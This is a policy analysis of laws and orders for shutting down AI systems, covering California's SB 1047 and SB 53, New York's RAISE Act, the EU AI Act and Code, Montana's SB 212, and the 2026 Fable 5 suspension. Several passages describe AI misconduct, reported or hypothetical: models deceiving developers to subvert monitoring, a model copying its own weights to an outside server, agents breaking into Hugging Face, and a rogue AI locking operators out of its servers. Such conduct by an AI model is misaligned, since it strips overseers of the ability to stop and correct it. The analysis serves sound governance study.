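The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. In 2024 these two tests gave similar results. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which cost $139 million at $2 an hour. At $1 an hour, the same run would have cost $69 million and would not have been covered. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations, but it could have adjusted the dollar amounts only for inflation.

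The bill also covered some models made by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model.

"Full shutdown" meant stopping the training of a covered model and the operation of any covered models and "covered model derivatives" that the developer controlled. Derivatives included unmodified copies and copies combined with other software. The bill required the developer to be able to do this "promptly" but did not define the word.

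A developer carrying out a shutdown had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. If an electricity company used the model to balance its grid, for example, the developer might have to warn the company before cutting it off. This requirement was weaker than the AI Act's requirement that a system halt in a safe state, because the developer only had to consider the risk, but it did cover effects beyond the developer's own machines.

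The bill required the developer to describe in detail the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown. The description was part of a written safety protocol, which the developer had to publish with limited redactions and make available in full to the state's attorney general. The developer chose the conditions but had to follow the protocol as written and make senior staff responsible for doing so. Knight Capital's technicians had no such guidance when their router malfunctioned. The bill did not expressly require anyone to rehearse a shutdown, so a developer might have discovered only in an emergency that its procedure didn't work.

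Operators of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations a second had a parallel duty. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to identify the customer and be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models. A cloud company could then have cut off a model even if its developer could not or would not.

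A developer could have been fined only if its violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The fine could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, or 30% for a repeat violation. If a developer had never built a shutdown capability, but no harm or imminent threat had resulted, the attorney general could have asked a court to order the developer to build one, but could not have obtained the fine.

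### Which copies did the clause reach?

Suppose a developer spends $150 million training a model and runs it as a chatbot on rented servers. It also spends $2 million fine-tuning a copy for an insurance company, which runs the copy under licence on its own machines. A year later the developer publishes the weights, and thousands of people download them.

| What is running | Did the developer have to be able to stop it? |
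|---|---|
| The original training run | Yes |
| The chatbot on rented servers | Yes |
| The insurer's fine-tuned copy | Unclear |
| Copies that other people downloaded | No |

It is unclear whether the developer controlled the insurer's copy, because the bill did not define "controlled". The licence might let the developer order the insurer to stop using the copy but give the developer no technical means of enforcing the order. A court would have had to decide whether that contractual right amounted to control. If the copy had run on the developer's servers, a court would almost certainly have found that the developer controlled it.

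That copy raised a second problem, because the bill's definition of a derivative mentioned fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this left out a copy fine-tuned for $2 million, although a heavily modified copy is presumably more of a concern than an expensive one. This looks like a drafting mistake, and a court could have avoided the problem by treating the insurer's copy as the covered model itself, or as a copy combined with other software.

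The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* confirmed that the developer's shutdown duty did not cover downloaded copies outside its control. Someone else might still have had to be able to stop a few of them. A company that fine-tuned a downloaded copy heavily enough became a developer with its own shutdown duty, and if a company ran a copy on a very large rented cluster, the cluster's operator could have cut it off. Neither duty covered a copy on a few servers in someone's office.

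Earlier drafts of the clause covered more copies of each model than the final version did. In the version that the California Legislature printed on 8 April 2024, full shutdown applied to all copies and derivatives on every device "within custody, control, or possession of a person". Because the wording was "a person" instead of the developer, opponents could reasonably read it as including everyone who had downloaded the model. However, that draft exempted a developer from the shutdown duty once it had certified that its model was very unlikely to have dangerous capabilities. Later amendments removed this exemption.

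### Would it have ended open release?

The strongest opposition to the shutdown clause came from people who build on published models. Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in *Fortune* in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to use downloaded models that somebody might delete. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* described a related fear that companies like Meta would stop publishing models and leave start-ups with nothing to build on.

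State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, replied that the clause applied only to models in the developer's possession. According to Transformer's *Wiener*, he promised amendments to clarify both this point and the $100 million threshold, which was meant to reassure smaller companies. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* likewise described the duty as a "kill switch" for model instances under the developer's control.

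Wiener was right about the shutdown clause in the final bill, which gave nobody the power or duty to delete a downloaded copy. But opponents had a better argument about other parts of the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, objected in a letter published by the committee's Democrats that developers would publish fewer models if they were liable for other people's misuse. The final bill still required developers to take reasonable care that derivatives of their models did not pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and it prohibited them from releasing a model that posed such a risk. Since nobody can recall published weights, a cautious company might well have kept its model private.

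The amendment that protected open release also left a large gap in the shutdown requirement, because publishing a model's weights could permanently reduce the share of running copies that the developer had to be able to stop. Only the separate ban on unreasonably risky releases could prevent this, and that ban depended on the developer recognising the danger beforehand.

Lofgren also questioned whether the science was ready. In a letter to the speaker of the California Assembly, the House Science Committee Democrats described AI safety as an unsolved technical problem and said the standards and tests needed to carry out the bill were significantly underdeveloped. This is a serious objection to a duty to measure catastrophic risk. It is less convincing against the shutdown clause, at least for models on a developer's own servers, because companies already knew how to turn off servers. It is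 less clear whether turning them off would stop an advanced system that resisted.

### Why Newsom vetoed the bill

Newsom's objections in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) concerned which models the bill covered and what evidence supported it. He referred only to "certain safeguards and policies" and did not mention shutdown.

He argued that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would have imposed strict standards on a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. He wanted regulation to rest on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

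Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting to prevent one, and he accepted that California might have to act alone. But Teri Olle, whose organisation had co-sponsored the bill, said in Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) that his veto forfeited the country's most promising opportunity for responsible guardrails.

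Newsom's veto message does not fully explain why he rejected the bill. In it, he criticised the bill for covering models based on training compute rather than how people use them. Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, which also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of their use. SB 53 left out the shutdown requirement, which he had not mentioned in the veto message.

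### What SB 53 kept

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group on frontier models, with Li as one of its leaders. Its June 2025 report recommended transparency and incident reporting, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB 53 Passes the Legislature*. The newsletter called the resulting bill, SB 53, a weaker sequel to SB 1047.

In its analysis of SB 53, a California Assembly committee described amendments that would have required developers to disclose whether they retained the ability to shut down a model under their control in a critical incident. The committee stressed that, unlike SB 1047, the amendments would not require developers to have that ability. The enacted law, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), does not require the disclosure either.

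Instead, a large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks, protects unreleased weights and responds to critical safety incidents. The framework must also cover risks from the company's internal use of its own models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight mechanisms. A good framework would presumably explain how the company would stop such a model, but a company could arguably comply by describing only investigations and notifications.

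A voluntary promise of shutdown has some legal force. If a large developer fails to follow its own framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The risk of a penalty gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. A company that promises to stop a model after a certain warning sign is bound by that promise until it changes the framework. It may change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

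The penalty is also small for companies of this size. By comparison, SB 1047 would have allowed a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation involving a model that cost $1 billion in computing power.

SB 53 treats loss of control as both a risk to assess and an event to report. Catastrophic risks include a model evading its developer's or user's control and contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report a loss of control that causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Reports are normally due within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

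### New York moves closer to California

New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026) replaced the original provisions with text close to SB 53. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

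New York's amended act requires large developers to publish a framework and every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists no requirement that developers be able to shut a model down. The act's definitions related to loss of control match California's.

New York is stricter in other ways. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having facts that support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. They must describe "in detail" how they handle the matters in their framework, whereas California requires them to describe how they "approach" those matters. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by developers, will enforce the act. Law firms describe the penalties differently. DWT gives $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million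 for later ones, while Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives a cap of $1 million per violation.

The new office can also write rules to implement the act, a broader power than California's law gives its enforcement agency. It could probably require developers to explain how they would halt a model after an incident. A rule requiring them to have a working shutdown capability would be easier to challenge, because the act doesn't impose that duty.

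### The EU's rules for models with systemic risk

The EU regulates the largest models separately from the high-risk systems covered by Article 14. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Article 55 does not mention a stop button, but it requires the provider of such a model to evaluate it, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

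The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how providers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign. Every signatory must assess four risks from these models: loss of control, which includes being unable to shut a model down; chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

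This is the closest any successor rule comes to SB 1047. A provider that follows the Code has to consider whether it could still shut its model down. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting access, or withdrawing the model. But the Code leaves the choice of measures largely to the provider and does not specifically require a shutdown capability. The Commission gained the power to enforce Article 55 in August 2026 and can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also restrict or withdraw a model.

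A near miss makes the differences between these rules easier to see. Suppose a model copies its own weights to an outside server while its developer is testing it for ordinary office work. Staff take six hours to find and stop the copy, and nobody is hurt.

| Rule | Must the developer be able to stop a model? | Must it report this incident? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Yes, if it controls the model | Yes, within 72 hours, if the escape increased the risk of a critical harm |
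| SB 53 | No | Only if the model deceived the developer in a way that showed a materially increased catastrophic risk; within 15 days |
| RAISE Act | No | The same test as SB 53, but within 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Not expressly | Probably, within five days, as a serious cybersecurity breach |

California and New York require most reports of lost control only when someone is injured, so they may miss the incidents that would best show whether developers can stop their models. This is an odd choice for laws meant mainly to gather evidence, since factories and airlines learn a great deal from near misses.

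### Montana removes its shutdown clause

Montana considered a shutdown duty for organisations that use AI. As introduced in January 2025, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) applied to critical infrastructure that an AI system controlled wholly or partly. The bill required the deployer to be able to disable the system's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. The deployer also needed a fallback plan for running the facility without AI, and had to review the plan every year and test it.

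This clause had several features of a good industrial stop. If an AI system controlled the chlorine dose at a water treatment plant, the safe state would have been manual control by a human operator, and the plant would have had to check that this worked. The main objections to SB 1047 did not apply because the clause did not involve published model weights or start-ups training large models.

The bill's sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, requested the amendment that removed it. As enacted, the Montana Legislature's *SB 212* (2025) requires only a "reasonable" risk management policy that considers a recognised standard. The deployer writes this policy after putting the system into operation, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is sufficient. The provision does not require the plant's staff to be able to take over.

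The amendment also limited the duty to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a term the act does not define. The act exempts narrow procedural tasks, and the water company could argue that adjusting a chlorine dose is one.

Most of the act instead creates a "right to compute", under which the state may restrict the private use of computing resources only where demonstrably necessary for a compelling government interest. The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI-controlled infrastructure as one such interest. The enacted version replaced this with ensuring that a facility develops a risk management policy. A state agency would therefore find it harder to defend a shutdown requirement than under the original text. The governor signed the bill on 16 April 2025, but Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still listed it in January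 2026 as "requiring shutdowns".

### Congress and the threat of pre-emption

Federal law could override the state laws. Both SB 53 and SB 1047 stated that they would not apply to the extent that federal law pre-empted them. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump issued an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome" national standard. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the agencies need a court to agree with them. DWT thinks the California and New York laws could be prime targets.

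In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that, in return, leading developers would face audits every six months. Labour unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft, House Democrats rejected it within hours, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

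The House later received the FRONTIER Act, which *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) described as a possible first comprehensive federal framework for overseeing frontier AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws, and let the federal government block unsafe models. The power to block a release could prevent some harm that a shutdown would come too late to stop. But it would not ensure that anyone could halt a model already running, including one that a company used only internally.

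As of early December 2026, Congress has enacted none of these proposals. Any bill not passed before the new Congress begins in January will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. If Congress then overrides the state laws without adopting something similar, companies could lose even their current duty to describe how they respond to incidents.

### Why legislators chose disclosure

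The simplest explanation is that, after the veto, Wiener needed a bill Newsom would sign, and Newsom's working group had recommended transparency. New York's governor had similar concerns about broad obligations, and federal pressure gave both states a reason to avoid stricter rules. Copying California also let New York answer the complaint that companies would face a different law in every state.

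Disclosure also required little new work from the companies. SB 53's findings note that the major developers had already adopted and published safety frameworks voluntarily. The legislature could make this practice a legal duty without deciding what made a model safe. A shutdown requirement would have meant deciding how fast "promptly" was, what counted as control, and who would test the result.

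Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents SB 53 as a way to gather the evidence needed for later regulation without halting development of a valuable technology, which is a reasonable argument for taking this step first. If legislators had fixed a technical requirement in 2024, it might have suited that year's chatbots but failed for AI agents running on many companies' systems.

That argument doesn't explain why California dropped the requirement that developers disclose whether they could shut down their models. Disclosure would have cost companies very little and produced the kind of evidence the working group wanted. The argument also doesn't explain Montana's choice, because an infrastructure operator can test whether its staff can run a plant by hand. Legislators in both states gave up more than they had to, given the uncertainty about the technology.

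## Can a government order an AI system to be switched off?

Many governments can order a company to switch off an AI system, but usually only within their own territory, and only the copies that the company controls. This power is separate from any duty the company has to be able to stop its system. In June 2026 no American law required Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to be able to shut its models down, but an order from the US Commerce Department took its two newest models offline worldwide within hours.

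### From a national finding to an EU-wide ban

The EU's procedure is much slower. Suppose that in 2028, once the AI Act's rules for CV-ranking tools apply, the Dutch market surveillance authority suspects that one of these tools discriminates. Under the European Commission's text of Article 79, the authority must evaluate the tool against the whole Act and cooperate with the national bodies that protect fundamental rights. The article sets no deadline for this evaluation, which may well be the longest step.

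Suppose the authority finds a breach on 1 March and the software company hasn't dealt with it by 22 March, when the maximum of 15 working days runs out. The authority must then restrict or ban the tool in the Netherlands and notify the Commission and the other member states. The ban is provisional but applies while the others consider it. They have three months to object. If nobody does, the ban counts as justified, and authorities elsewhere must restrict the tool too.

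If the French authority objects, the European Commission has six months from the Dutch notification to decide whether the ban is justified under Article 81 of the Act. A supermarket in Lyon could therefore keep using the tool until late September, six months after one in Utrecht had to stop. If the Commission sides with the Dutch, every member state must act against the tool. Otherwise, the Netherlands must lift its ban. Practices that the Act prohibits outright have shorter deadlines of 30 days for objections and 60 days for a decision.

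Under the European Commission's *Article 82*, an authority that finds that a high-risk system follows the rules but is still dangerous must require the company to remove the risk. This is useful if a technical standard turns out to be wrong. Article 80, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 80 Procedure for dealing with AI systems classified by the provider*, covers systems that their provider has classified as not high-risk, so a company can't escape scrutiny just by classifying its system that way.

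All of this depends on national authorities that can do the work. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission about their single contact point for market surveillance, but only eight had done so by March 2026 (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

The European Commission can act on general-purpose models without waiting for a national authority. *Article 93* of the EU AI Act lets it "request" that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

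Before requesting a measure, the Commission's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as the most extreme measures. Article 93 requires an evaluation and a "serious and substantiated concern" before the Commission requests mitigation, but for a recall it requires only that the request be necessary and appropriate. A court would presumably expect at least as much evidence for the harsher measure.

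It is also unclear what recalling a model would involve, because the Act defines recall only for AI systems. The provider could cut off Europeans who use the model on its servers, but not those who have downloaded the weights.

As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have used this power. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that it could recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

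The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission also has to find out about a danger in time to act. After two OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, an MEP who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, 高 reported.

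### What orders have stopped so far

Most of the orders that have stopped AI systems came from authorities using older laws on privacy, communications, road safety or consumer protection.

| Order | Legal basis | Speed | What stopped | What went on running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, ChatGPT, March 2023 | GDPR | OpenAI blocked Italian users within about a day | ChatGPT in Italy, for four weeks | ChatGPT elsewhere, and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which used an OpenAI model |
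| Italy, DeepSeek, January 2025 | GDPR | Two days after the regulator's first questions | DeepSeek's lawful use of Italians' data; its app had just left Italian app stores | Downloaded copies of the model, including those on other companies' servers |
| Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, Grok, January 2026 | Communications and internet law | Within weeks of a surge in sexualised fake images | Ordinary access to Grok, for up to about three weeks | Grok elsewhere, and locally for people who got round the block |
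| California, Cruise, October 2023 | Permits for driverless cars | 22 days after the accident, then immediately | Cruise's cars without a driver on California's public roads | Cars with a safety driver, and driverless cars in other states until Cruise paused them |
| US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Everalbum, 2021 | Consumer protection law | A settlement after an investigation | Models built with users' photos | Models built with other data |

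Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order did not require OpenAI to turn off a model, but a chatbot can hardly serve people without processing their personal data. The Garante could issue the order before hearing OpenAI's full case. OpenAI resumed service in Italy after it gave users more information, added an age check and let people object to the use of their data for training.

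The same power worked less well against DeepSeek, a Chinese company that told the Garante it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. The order also did not address use of the model's published weights, which an Italian firm could download and run without sending anything to China.

Internet providers carried out the blocks on Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, so the governments did not need the company's cooperation. Users could easily evade the blocks with a VPN, which makes them appear to be in another country. The governments lifted the blocks after xAI and its sister platform X promised or introduced safeguards. The blocks and investigations in larger markets probably both contributed to the companies' response.

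California had more power over Cruise because a company can't legally run driverless cars there without a permit. The state's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's permits because it considered the cars unsafe and said the company had misrepresented information about them. A chatbot needs no such permit, so a regulator has to find a breach or an emergency before it can stop one.

The FTC's orders are the most permanent of these, because a company that has deleted a model can't simply restart it. Everalbum, a photo storage company, had to delete the face recognition models it had developed with users' photos. In 2023 the FTC banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for surveillance. Rite Aid also had to tell other companies to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms they had built from those images. But the FTC bases such orders on how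 a company obtained or used data, so it would have much weaker grounds for ordering the deletion of a dangerous model trained on lawfully collected data.

### The order that took Fable 5 offline

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June 2026, three days after the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two shared an underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred access by foreign nationals anywhere, including the company's foreign employees, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so it cut off all users. Both models were offline by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*, while Anthropic's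 other models kept running.

The worldwide shutdown was therefore partly an accident. If Anthropic had known its customers' nationalities, it could have kept serving Americans, some of whom might also have misused the model. Export law controls who may receive a technology, so it is poorly suited to a model that would be dangerous no matter who used it, or one that its own developer could not control.

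The two sides disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, as describing the result as a working cyber weapon and accusing Anthropic of refusing to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic considered the weakness minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that eight other models, some much weaker, could all write the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic was defending its own product, but outsiders could repeat the comparison to check it.

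Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later defended the order before lawmakers, saying it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and pointing to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, according to S&P Global. Anthropic reported that researchers from the same centre considered its safeguards extraordinarily strong both before and after the episode. These accounts are hard to reconcile, though strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw.

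Anthropic trained a filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the company restored access the next day.

No court had approved the order beforehand. The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs an export licence. Just Security explained that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip equipment. But Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known export control on a particular frontier model.

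The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter covered every foreign national but cited a rule about military intelligence users from countries such as Russia and China. Fable 5's users receive its answers but never see its weights, and the department has generally treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to cover remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not.

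Commerce's rules do not treat giving a foreign national a finished program in the United States as an export of its source code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the program. This weakens one reply Commerce could make, that a foreign rival can ask a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* still described the authority as unsettled after the government eased the block.

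### Emergency powers in the United States and Britain

An American president has other emergency powers, but Congress wrote none of the main ones for AI. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president restrict transactions in which foreigners have an interest once he has declared an emergency over a threat from abroad. It does not allow controls on "informational materials", and a court might decide that a chatbot's answers qualify. The act is also poorly suited to a case in which an American company has lost control of a model in an American data centre.

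The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president close facilities for "wire communication" if he proclaims a war or a threat of war. A government lawyer could argue that this includes a data centre connected to the internet, but a data centre mainly stores and processes information, and an accident with an AI model is not obviously a threat of war. The Defense Production Act is better known in AI policy because the Biden administration used it to demand information from developers, but it mainly lets the government make companies produce things.

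In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make emergency regulations on almost any subject, including the destruction of property. The emergency must threaten serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, and have begun or be about to begin. Ministers must show that the measure is urgent and that existing law may not be enough. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.

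An AI system that was already disabling hospitals would probably meet this test. A worrying laboratory result is much less certain to meet it, because ministers would have to argue that the damage was about to happen. Ministers did not use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic, so courts have had no chance to settle such questions.

A law that expressly let ministers shut down data centres would remove some of the doubt about their authority. Using the power safely would still be difficult, because a data centre running a dangerous model may also host a hospital's records and a bank's payments. Ministers would need to know which servers ran the model, or accept the harm from stopping everything. Closing a data centre in the UK also wouldn't stop a model running in the US.

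### Proposals for a deliberate halt

Several proposals would replace improvised orders with a power designed for AI. Shortly before the Fable order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In October the company told Governor Newsom that California should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky models*).

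A court could act quickly, because American judges can issue temporary orders within a day or so and hear the full case later. The government would have to show its evidence to someone outside the dispute, which the Commerce Department did not have to do in June. But judges would depend heavily on technical experts, many of whom work for the companies or their rivals.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's Barnett and Scher proposed that governments build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development and use around the world. Governments could build it before they agreed on whether to use it, so someone who thinks a catastrophe unlikely could still support building it.

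MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes what a halt might require. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and would monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the training limit. The monitoring threshold is set this low to make secret training across many small clusters impractical.

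Such a limit would stop companies from training successors to models that people already use. It would have to last until researchers could make more advanced systems safe, which might take decades. Whether the limit is worth such a large sacrifice depends mostly on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is, and MIRI's estimate is far higher than most governments'.

Rival states pose a separate difficulty. If one country halts alone, its competitors can carry on, and a country that hides a data centre gains an advantage over those that comply. MIRI argues that the United States and China would each have reason to join a halt if they believed that nobody could control the system that won the race. The argument is coherent, but it requires both governments to hold this belief at the same time and to trust the inspections. R Street Institute argued in the Fable case that export controls work only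 where there are physical chokepoints. Chips are easier to count than copies of software, so this objection applies less to limits on large clusters than to limits on a finished model.

A government could abuse the power to shut down AI systems even if everyone agreed on the risks. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order against Anthropic. This shows why any such power needs published criteria that apply to every developer, though it does not prove that the government acted out of hostility.

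### Power over the people who use it

Whoever can switch off a model has power over everyone who depends on it. When Fable 5 went offline, European customers lost access because of an American decision in which they had no say, and the European Commission warned that the US export controls should not be discriminatory (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Businesses had to find out which of their tools relied on the model. Greenberg Traurig pointed out that some tools might adopt the newest model automatically, so a company could depend on a model it had never chosen.

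The Pentagon had a similar worry about Anthropic. The company had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can exclude its products from defence work.

On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The majority agreed with the government that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August, a court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.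 In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the September ruling still stood in mid-November.

Whatever the government's motives, its argument has some merit. A commander could reasonably worry that a supplier might alter or withdraw a system during an operation. But SB 1047 would have required developers to keep much the same ability for safety reasons. A military customer could prevent such interference by running a copy on its own machines, but then the developer couldn't stop that copy in an emergency, and the public would have to rely on the armed forces to do it.

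## Would a mandated shutdown capability stop an advanced AI system?

A mandated shutdown capability would stop a model that runs only on servers its developer controls, if someone decides to use it in time. It would do little about copies that other people have. A very capable system might also hide the reasons for stopping it until it was too late.

### What it takes to stop a model

A large model is stored as a set of files containing its weights. To run it, a company loads the weights into the memory of a group of AI chips, and other software passes users' requests to the chips. A popular model runs as many identical copies at once. If a model's weights take up one terabyte, each running copy needs at least 13 Nvidia H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, but the stored files fit on an ordinary hard drive.

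| Action | Who can take it | What it stops | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a session | The user, or the company providing the service | One conversation or task | All other sessions, and the effects of anything the model has already done |
| Revoke access | The developer, or a cloud company that sells the model | Use by some customers or all of them | The model, which the developer's own staff may still be using |
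| Stop the servers | Whoever runs them | Every copy on those servers | Copies elsewhere, and the stored weights |
| Cut the power | The data centre's operator | Everything in the building, including unrelated work | Copies elsewhere, and the stored weights |
| Delete the weights | Each holder of a copy | Any restart from the deleted files | Backups, downloads and stolen copies |

The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 concerned only access and did not require Anthropic to stop its servers or delete anything. Two weeks later, the government let a limited set of vetted users back into Mythos 5, according to HSF Kramer (2026). Anthropic could not have restored their access if it had deleted the weights.

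The actions further down the table are cruder, but they depend less on software that a model might have tampered with. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) describes a hypothetical rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out its operators. The operators might then be unable to revoke access or stop the servers normally, but cutting the power doesn't require a password. This would work only if they also disconnected the data centre's backup batteries and generators, and if the AI didn't control that equipment too.

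Deleting a model's weights immediately after a shutdown would usually be a mistake, because investigators need them to find out what went wrong. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require a company to preserve the weights and operating records after an emergency shutdown order. However, someone could still steal the preserved weights or restart the model.

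### Four places a model can run

A legal duty achieves most when the developer hosts the model itself. The duty can then ensure that staff know how to stop every copy and that someone has the authority to order it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, which is aimed at this case, the Department of Homeland Security would require companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend risky accounts and shut the model down. The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them.

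The bill applies only to companies that offer the technology to others, so a developer that kept its most capable model for internal research might have no duty to be able to stop it. The revenue test is based on the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means a particular model, a new one would not meet the test because it had earned nothing the year before. The department could correct this, since the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

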